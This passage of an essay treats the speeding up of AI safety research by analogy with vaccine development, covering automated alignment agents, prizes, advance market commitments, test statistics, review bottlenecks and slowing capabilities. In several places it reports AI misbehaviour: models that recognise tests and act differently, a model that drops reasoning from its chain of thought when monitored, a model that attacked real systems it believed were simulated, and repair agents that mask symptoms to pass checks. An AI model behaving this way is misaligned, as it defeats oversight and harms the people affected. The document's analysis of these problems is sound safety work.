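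The comparison favored the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not present it as a fair contest. The humans could not test their ideas and revise them, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by luck with a standard deviation of two points, the winner would look about five points better than it was. On three of the seven faults, no human proposal both passed the capability check and scored above zero. A researcher allowed a single trial run might well have noticed the problem and fixed it. The volunteers may also not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Two of the three authors work for Anthropic, whose model did the research.

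An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors they used for training. A single human proposal could cost $1,200, at $150 an hour for eight hours. If each attempt takes half an hour of training, 150 attempts take 75 hours on one processor but 15 hours on five, and the agents can still learn from earlier results.

More agents would probably bring diminishing returns. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods used the same published technique. When the researchers stopped the agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23 percent. This suggests that sharing results helps, but each condition was run only once.

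Results did not differ measurably between thirty runs that began with a human's idea and thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This doesn't mean that agents can find the right question, because people had already chosen the ten faults and the benchmarks. The agents had what *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a "crisp" task, in which success is easy to verify. Deciding what an experiment implies about a far more capable system is "fuzzy", and experts can reasonably disagree about the answer.

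Chen and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, fixed faults in an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The result is promising, but the evaluation was less independent than in the other cases because Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that the researchers used to judge its work.

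Their method depends on quick feedback. Some faults may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to see them. If each attempt took a week, five agents would need 30 weeks for 150 attempts. A laboratory with enough processors could run all 150 in one week, but no attempt could build on another. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

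The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the work similarly in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. He expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of experimental work, including testing the methods people would use to check more conceptual research. If he is right, money spent on experiments could eventually help theory too.

### Paying for many directions at once

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body where Bowkis and his co-authors work, already funds alignment research in parallel. It opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business contributed computing time. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had chosen 60 projects in eight countries for the first round.

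The project covers work that is easy to divide among researchers, such as designing benchmarks and monitoring AI systems, but also theoretical subjects such as complexity theory and game theory. This is a sensible way to spread the money, because grants let several theorists start on different approaches now, even though they can't guarantee a proof by a given date.

The sums are small, however. Even if the first round used the whole fund, the average project would receive £450,000. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that American agencies committed more than $5 billion to 278 Genesis Mission projects in July 2026, or about $18 million each. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up scientific research in general.

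### Building the tests before the methods

In AI safety, the closest equivalent to at-risk investment in vaccine factories is building test facilities before anyone knows which safety method will need them.

The Federation of American Scientists gives a good example. To examine a model thoroughly, government researchers need to run it on their own computers, which must be secure enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the model. The cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced processors, whereas training one large model in 2024 took 16,000. Securing the cluster is the slow part because it requires new research as well as construction. Under the federation's plan, officials would start the research and procurement at once, begin building after 12 to 18 months, and use secure computers at national laboratories until the cluster is ready.

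The break-even formula for factories also applies here. Suppose the whole centre costs $275 million to set up, the top of the federation's range, and has a 50 percent chance of being needed. If starting early would save 18 months, doing so pays off when each month saved is worth more than about $15 million.

A general test facility is also a safer investment than a factory for one vaccine, because researchers can use it for many methods. Model organisms and the software that Chen and colleagues released for running their agents have the same advantage. A test built around one method is riskier, because it loses most of its value if researchers abandon that method.

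Test infrastructure goes out of date because benchmarks become too easy as models improve and processors age quickly. The Institute for Progress recommends cheaper preparation for technologies that are still too expensive, such as mathematically proving that critical software is secure. Governments would first pay for measurements that show when AI has made the work affordable, and fix the slow purchasing rules that would otherwise delay it. The same reasoning suggests that builders of a secure test centre should start with the security research and the building, which take longest, and buy the processors last.

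## Could buyers commit in advance to pay for AI safety results?

A promise to buy could work for a few AI safety products, mainly devices and security tools, but nobody could yet write one for a general solution to alignment. Direct proposals are rare. Kraprayoon suggests advance market commitments for secure clusters on which companies could train large models. A comment under *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions a group considering a commitment for AI safety credits. Prizes, which also pay for results, are more common, but they don't guarantee later sales, so they give a company little reason to prepare for production.

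### Which products could a buyer specify?

To commit in advance to pay for a safety result, a buyer must be able to describe the result before it exists and test it in a way the seller cannot game. Sellers must also believe that the buyer will pay. The commitment adds little if sellers could earn enough from other customers to justify the work.

| Product | Can the buyer specify it? | Can a test resist gaming? | Who could credibly pay? | Is the market too small? |
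|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices to verify agreements on AI use | Yes, for some functions | Fairly well, if testers are paid to cheat | Governments, philanthropists | Yes |
| Security tools | Yes | Fairly well, with expert review | Governments, AI companies | Partly |
| Tamper-resistant safeguards | Yes, for a stated attack | Only for attacks the testers think of | Governments, philanthropists | Probably |
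| Interpretability methods that predict behaviour | Partly | Partly, on hidden cases | AI companies, philanthropists | Partly |
| A general solution to alignment | No | No | Governments, AI companies | Not for a finished solution, but for the research behind it |

Verification devices would let one country or company check how another uses its AI chips. For example, a meter might detect from a data centre's power draw whether the centre is training a new model. The Institute for Progress thinks this kind of classification and faster cryptographic proofs of what a chip has computed are both defined well enough for a simple prize. Such devices have almost no market, because few people will buy them until there is an agreement to check, and governments may not sign an agreement they cannot check. A guaranteed order could create demand before an agreement exists. But barely 50 people work on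 the subject, and most of the technologies have no working prototype, so the institute also wants the research to be funded directly.

Security tools already have paying customers, so a purchase guarantee is most useful for people who cannot pay, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, and for protection that no company wants to develop alone. Kraprayoon puts defences against foreign states in the second group, since they need years of research and companies may not coordinate without a clear sign of demand.

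Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to stop a model from helping with, say, biological weapons even after someone has retrained it. A buyer could require a safeguard to survive an attacker who spends $10,000 on computing. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and attackers will have years to find a method that the testers missed.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A buyer could ask for a method that predicts which unfamiliar prompts will make a model deceive its users, and require the method to beat a forecast based on the model's past answers. It is hard to know whether success on today's models will carry over to more capable ones. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, worries that evaluations of AI systems aren't yet mature enough for governments to rely on.

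A general solution to alignment does not meet the first condition. Schmidt Sciences told applicants in its *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) that there was no universally agreed set of safety properties to prove about language models. Without an agreed set, a large reward would go to whoever persuaded the judges. Companies underinvest in the basic research, which Schmidt Sciences calls a global public good in *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, but this supports grants as much as it supports a purchase commitment.

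### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for work on a problem that had no objective test. It wanted a way to train an AI model to answer honestly whenever it knows the answer, even if people cannot check. Suppose a thief replaces a security camera's picture with a convincing fake. A model might correctly predict this but still tell its owners that nothing is wrong, because it has learned to give the answer people would believe.

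In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center offered up to $50,000 for proposed training methods. The centre's researchers looked for a situation in which each method would fail. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if it survived every published counterexample and the judges had to find a new one. Entrants did not have to solve the whole problem, and the centre awarded the money at its own discretion.

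The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its contest. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the top prize, and the centre later built its approach to the problem around a paper of its own. The contest would have been a failure if its only aim had been to buy a finished method, but the centre had said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and $274,000 was a modest price for that.

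### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The closest precedent for buying a working product is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. It offered $29.5 million in prizes for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help (DARPA, 2024). A semifinal cut the field from 42 teams to seven, and each finalist received $2 million to continue, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second. DARPA published the final's scoring guide five months in advance.

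The fullest account is by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also had the organisers' data and the code of all seven finalists. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. Most were newly written, so that language models could not have memorised them. The systems then ran for about 143 hours. Proving that a flaw existed earned up to two points and repairing it up to six, and both rewards fell by as much as half with delay. The organisers also reduced a team's score on each task according to r, the share of its submissions that were correct. The published examples fit a multiplier of:

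1 − (1 − r)^4

A team that was right half the time lost 6 percent of its points, and one that was right 40 percent of the time lost 13 percent. The penalty was mild, but it moved Theori from second place to third.

The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best methods, because several systems broke down partway through. The winner scored nearly 80 percent more than the runner-up largely because its system kept running.

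The finalists had to release their code to accept their prizes. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS*, by Chin, Kim and colleagues, found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside their original teams. The code depended on a cloud environment that no longer existed, and the winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines. Chin and colleagues adapted the winning system to run without that cloud environment and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that the team is now working with the Linux Foundation to make such systems practical.

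The original teams had more success with their own systems. DARPA had set aside another $1.4 million to reward them for using the systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had earned $830,000 of it and found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take an interest, and Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. DARPA paid for and got systems that could win a contest, but a buyer who wants people to use a product also has to pay for installation and maintenance.

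### Interpretability prizes

The AI company Martian has offered $1 million, part of it as grants, for interpretability research. It is focusing on how models write code because code is easy to test. It wants explanations that are causal, useful to engineers, general and able to scale to the largest models. These aims are sensible, but they leave the judges to decide what counts as success.

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is closer to a fixed test. Entrants receive validation data and baseline methods to beat. Submissions close on 25 October 2026, and the organisers will then spend two weeks checking results and technical reports, so it is too early to judge the outcome. Neither contest commits anyone to buy the winning method.

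### Draft terms for a verification device

Suppose several governments want a meter that attaches to a data centre's power equipment and reports only whether the chips are training a model or answering users' requests. The terms might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Specification | The meter catches at least 95 percent of training runs that last a day or more, even if the operator disguises them. It raises a false alarm on at most 1 percent of honest days and transmits nothing else. |
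| Independent test | A laboratory with no stake in the sale stages 181 disguised one-day training runs and 473 honest days. The meter may miss four runs and raise one false alarm. |
| Price | The governments buy 20,000 meters at $10,000 each from the first company to pass. They hold back a fifth of the price for two years, and the company loses it if outsiders find a cheap way to fool the meter. |
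| Early-delivery bonus | The company earns $2,000 for each working meter installed by an agreed date, less $250 for each month of delay. |
| Cancellation | Before any company passes, the governments can withdraw by paying each approved team's documented costs, up to $10 million. After a pass, they must buy at least half the order. |

The test allows up to four misses in 181 disguised runs so that it rarely rejects good meters. A meter that catches only 95 percent of disguised runs has a 5 percent chance of passing, while one that catches 99 percent has a 96 percent chance. A shorter test of 59 runs with no misses allowed would also give the first meter about a 5 percent chance of passing, but it would reject the second almost half the time. The full test takes 654 machine-days, or a little over two months on ten machines.

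The price depends on the company's risk. If development costs $40 million and has a 25 percent chance of success, a success must earn $160 million above production costs for the company to break even on average. If each meter costs $2,000 to make, the order earns exactly that. The bonus then has to compensate the company for the money it might not get back. If several companies compete, each has a smaller chance of being first, and the governments would have to pay more or divide the order. Smaller companies would also need some money at the start, as DARPA's finalists did, and access to test machines, since a single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

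For the whole order, the bonus is worth $5 million a month. Unlike Moderna's, it depends on installation and not on authorization.

The governments would put the money in a trust and would get it back only if they cancelled or nobody passed within five years. The laboratory would decide who had passed. If the user pays part of the price, as Kremer and his co-authors proposed for vaccines, that share should come from the government that relies on the readings, because a data centre's owner might prefer a meter that is easy to fool.

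### Passing the test without solving the problem

A company that is paid to pass a test may pass it without solving the problem behind it. For example, Zhang and colleagues gave two general-purpose repair agents the flaws from DARPA's final. They checked automatically that each repaired program could still be built, no longer crashed and passed its functional tests. Experts then reviewed the repairs that passed and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some repairs had only hidden the symptom. An agent might, for instance, limit how many times an endless loop could repeat. Even the more accurate finalists got 16 to 21 percent of their repairs wrong.

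Hidden tests make it harder to prepare for particular questions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, which rewards reasoning ability rather than safety, uses a set of puzzles that entrants never see. But a hidden test covers only the failures that its designers imagined. For the meter, the Institute for Progress suggests a better approach, a contest that pays teams to break mock agreements without being caught. The buyer must also limit retries, because a meter that catches exactly 95 percent of disguised runs has about a 40 percent chance of passing that part of the test at least once in ten attempts.

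Paying in stages limits how much a buyer can lose on a bad test and gives the buyer a chance to improve it. DARPA's semifinal required teams to prove a flaw before they could earn points for repairing it, which penalised systems good at repairs but poor at finding flaws. The organisers dropped the requirement for the final. But if a buyer changes the rules too often, companies will stop trusting its promise to pay.

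Expert judgement catches more than an automatic check, and it can require little work. Reviewing each agent's repairs, for example, took about one person-week. But the more freedom the experts have, the less certain a seller can be of getting paid. The Alignment Research Center could reserve full discretion because its entrants risked only their time, whereas a company about to spend $40 million will want a written rule. Experts are therefore most useful as a final check on a product that has already passed a measurable test, and with published grounds for rejection. A general solution to alignment has no such test, so the experts would have to decide the whole question. Grants and small prizes for promising ideas are a better way to pay for that work.

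## Which checks in AI safety research need time that money cannot replace?

Money can speed up tests of AI systems more easily than it can speed up vaccine trials, because a developer can copy a model. A vaccine company that wants 10,000 volunteers has to recruit 10,000 people, but an AI company with enough processors can run 10,000 identical copies of a model at once. Other checks take time no matter how many copies the company runs.

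| Check | What can happen at the same time | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | Millions of prompts, on many copies | Almost nothing |
| Long tasks | Many copies working on many tasks | The length of the longest task |
| Behaviour in real use | Many users | Changes in what users, attackers and the model do over months |
| Independent replication | Several teams repeating one result | Getting the first result, then rebuilding the experiment |
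| Expert review | Different experts reading different results | Understanding each result, and training more experts |
| Retesting after a fix | All the tests of one version | Each round of fixes, because the next depends on the last result |

Repeated retesting can cause a long delay. Each fix changes the model, so clean results from the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Suppose a full set of tests takes two weeks and diagnosing and fixing the faults takes another two, so five rounds take 20 weeks. If extra processors cut each set of tests to a day, the five rounds still take about 11 weeks.

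### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model completes 3,000 test runs without a dangerous failure. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, it could fail dangerously up to 1,000 times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three million test runs without a dangerous failure.

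This is affordable for short prompts but may not be for long tasks. The research agents that Chen and colleagues used cost about $4 an hour, so three million 48-hour runs would cost about $576 million. Someone also has to check each run for failures, which at ten minutes a run would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. An automatic checker is much faster, but any failure it misses will count as a clean run.

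The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Three thousand versions of one request are good evidence only about that request.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

A cheaper approach is to estimate, before anyone has seen a failure, how often it will occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query. For example, it may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply once. The study defines a query's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour.

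Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

They estimated the constants C and k from the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then applied the formula to much larger numbers of queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the left side of the formula has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and it should fall by a third of its remaining value with each further factor of ten. One query in 10,000 should therefore reach about 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 about 1.7 percent.

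The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes they tried, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Some forecasts were far off, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, though the probabilities were mostly tiny.

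This is useful as an early warning but too imprecise to certify that a model is safe. Jones and colleagues tried it only on simulated deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of queries. They also assumed that the test queries resemble real ones, but attackers change their requests when they learn what works.

### When a model recognises a test

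A vaccine works the same way inside and outside a trial, but a language model may not, because it can detect signs that it is being tested. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could recognise a test around half the time.

Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises half of them. Only 1,500 of its 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about its ordinary behaviour, so the upper limit on its failure rate doubles to 1 in 500. Even that limit is optimistic because it assumes the recognised tests are a random half. A scenario that invites a model to steal data may look more like a test than a request to correct grammar does. If the model recognises every dangerous scenario as a test, even a billion clean runs would provide no evidence about how it acts when the danger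 is real. The forecasting method would fail too, because it would extend a curve that describes only the model's behaviour in tests.

Researchers also read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that Astra can fill this text with irrelevant sentences and still answer correctly, which its predecessor could not do. In tests of whether it would take destructive actions, Astra left out much of its reasoning, especially when it knew it was being monitored. OpenAI is working on a remedy called confessions, in which a model earns a separate reward in training for reporting truthfully how it did a task. The confessions have been overwhelmingly truthful in tests, but that evidence is also weaker if the model knows it is being tested.

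A gradual release avoids part of the problem because the queries come from real users. Suppose a developer starts with 1 percent of the million daily uses. After 30 days without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 for the failure rate. A full release would produce the same 300,000 uses in about seven hours, but people need time to notice a failure and investigate it. If that takes three days and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the gradual release causes about 30 failures before anyone acts, and the full release causes about 3,000. A gradual release helps only with failures that people can detect and survive.

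A model in real use can still believe it is being tested. Anthropic's Mythos model attacked a real company's systems after writing in its reasoning that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

### When people cannot review fast enough

Software companies have already found that checking work can take longer than producing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With successive generations of AI tools, coding activity rose by up to 180 percent. But MIT Sloan reports that the developers started only 50 percent more projects and published 30 percent more releases, and that app downloads did not rise correspondingly.

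Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, and with equal weights, output is:

[½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

Here A is the AI contribution and H is the human contribution, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, a 180 percent increase, raises output by 24 percent. Raising A further, without limit, adds only two more percentage points. If A rises to 2.8 and H doubles, output more than doubles. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result implies that a laboratory with plenty of AI agents should spend its next dollar on reviewers.

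Companies can also respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests (proposed code changes). Ten months later they had roughly done so. The company's total number of pull requests had tripled, and each reviewer was handling twice as many as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

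The quality measures barely changed. Engineers still merged most of the proposed changes and did not have to undo a larger share of them afterwards. This is evidence that human review was not always necessary. But a high merge rate is weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems. The company also sells customer-support software, where engineers can usually undo a bad change. By contrast, a flaw in the code that trains a model may become part of the model, and removing it can mean retraining the model.

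Research is even harder to check, because a wrong conclusion may pass every available test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. They did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They spent less than half the money, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

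The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. A second run on one of the questions, with a different model, failed in much the same way. The sample is small because good review is slow. Grading took days and required experts on the exact question. Ordinary peer review is faster but unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

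In this experiment, AI reviewers raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, and never recommended acceptance. They may therefore be able to reject much bad work before it reaches an expert. Approving a safety method is riskier, because a mistake could put an unsafe system into use.

Laboratories can hire more reviewers, but it takes years to become an expert, and heavy use of AI may slow that training. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments in which AI assistance left developers worse at understanding and debugging code. They propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody could, work on that piece would stop until somebody did. The audits would deliberately slow research to a pace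 people can follow. They are only a proposal, and a person who can explain an experiment may still be wrong about what it implies.

### Setting the bar before the results

The FDA published its efficacy thresholds before the large American trials began, and a result that was too uncertain counted as a failure. Rodriguez points out that AI companies mostly set their own thresholds, grade their own models and can change the rules later. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

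Astra shows why the burden of proof matters. After OpenAI found that the model was extremely good at hacking, the company took the costly precaution of pausing its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. But by Rodriguez's account, the testers then told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. An FDA reviewer who could not tell whether a vaccine worked would have refused to authorize it.

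A comparable rule for AI, with invented numbers, might require the upper limit on the rate of one named type of severe failure to be below 1 in 100,000. That would take 300,000 runs with no failures, or about 474,000 with one failure. The result would be void if the model recognised more than 5 percent of the tests. An outside body would write the tests, keep them secret and decide whether the model had passed.

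If developers try to fix a fault and then repeat the same tests, they may only have taught the model to pass those tests, so each round needs new ones. The outside body could prepare several sets in advance, without knowing how many it will use, so that writing them doesn't delay the next round.

The harder problem is that a numerical rule covers only dangers people can define. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which 14 called automated AI research a serious or primary risk. But researchers doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line for it. One said that the more concrete the line is, the less it relates to the broader danger.

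For such dangers, a company can write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Korbak and colleagues outlined one in 2025 for deploying a closely monitored model that might be misaligned. Bodkin and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. A safety case also takes time to check. Under one proposed auditing standard, every level above the lowest gives outsiders deep access to a company for at least several months. If the auditors start while the model is still in development, much of that time can overlap with other work, as the vaccine trial phases did in 2020.

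### Gaining time by slowing capability work

Developers can also gain time for these checks by improving AI capabilities more slowly. In their recommendations, Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI capabilities at about seven months in software and five in cybersecurity. At that pace, by the end of a year-long study of one model, the newest models would be about 3.3 times as capable in software and 5.3 times as capable in cybersecurity. If capabilities in software doubled every 14 months instead, the newest models would be only about 1.8 times as capable, and the study would be more relevant to the models in use.

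In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown, at least among American companies. According to the Hindustan Times, he argued that slowing down would let them put more resources into operating carefully. In one of that year's hacking incidents, a contractor told Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation but left them connected to the internet. More time could prevent some mistakes like this, but it does not guarantee better work, since the vaccine manufacturer Emergent had a four-month pause and still lost every batch it made afterwards.

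Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center wants developers to slow down now. In lectures he and Wiblin posted in November 2026, he said that building AI as fast and as easily as possible would make the chance of an AI takeover something like a coin flip. He called this a subjective judgement with no model behind it. He doesn't expect progress to slow by itself and sees no evidence that it will in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also expects large parts of AI development to become so hard to follow that people will have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems. If he is right, people should first do the checks that depend on human understanding.

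The Institute for Progress prefers to prepare now and slow down only if AI research crosses a defined danger threshold. It points out that even a paced form of automated research could improve AI much faster than today. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent measurements had shown no recent acceleration in capabilities, so an immediate slowdown might give up new medicines and economic growth to prevent an acceleration that isn't happening. But *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that newer data are consistent with the pace having roughly doubled in the past 6 to 12 months. The conditional plan makes sense if officials can detect the threshold and act before developers are far beyond it, but a year of debate would be far too long with a doubling time of five months.

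The two main ways to slow development help with different checks. A checkpoint stops a company from making a model more powerful until the company has shown that the existing one is safe. This gives researchers time to study the model, including how it behaves over long tasks, but Rodriguez warns that a checkpoint is only as good as its tests. A speed limit, such as a cap on computing power, starts earlier and gives theorists and test-builders more time before the dangerous model exists. Developers can partly get around a cap by training better models with the same computing power.

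The most common objection is that a company that slows down alone will lose customers and staff to its rivals. The loss will grow if AI systems take over research, because a rival could then do several months of today's work during a one-month pause. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that companies worried about the pace are free to slow down, and that those appealing to the government are asking for protection from competition. He is right that they can act alone, as OpenAI briefly did, but a long pause would still set them too far back against their rivals. Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few dominant firms write the safety rules for everyone, which is a good reason to have an independent regulator write them. The FDA's two-month safety rule held back every vaccine company equally, so none fell behind by waiting.

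No regulator has that authority over both American and Chinese companies. President Trump has said that only China would gain from a slowdown. Christiano worries more that if a company builds a dangerous model and delays its release, someone may steal it and use it with fewer precautions. He therefore wants companies to improve their security before they need to stop. Money can buy some of that work, but the Institute for Progress says the government has yet to develop agreed guidelines for protecting models from theft.
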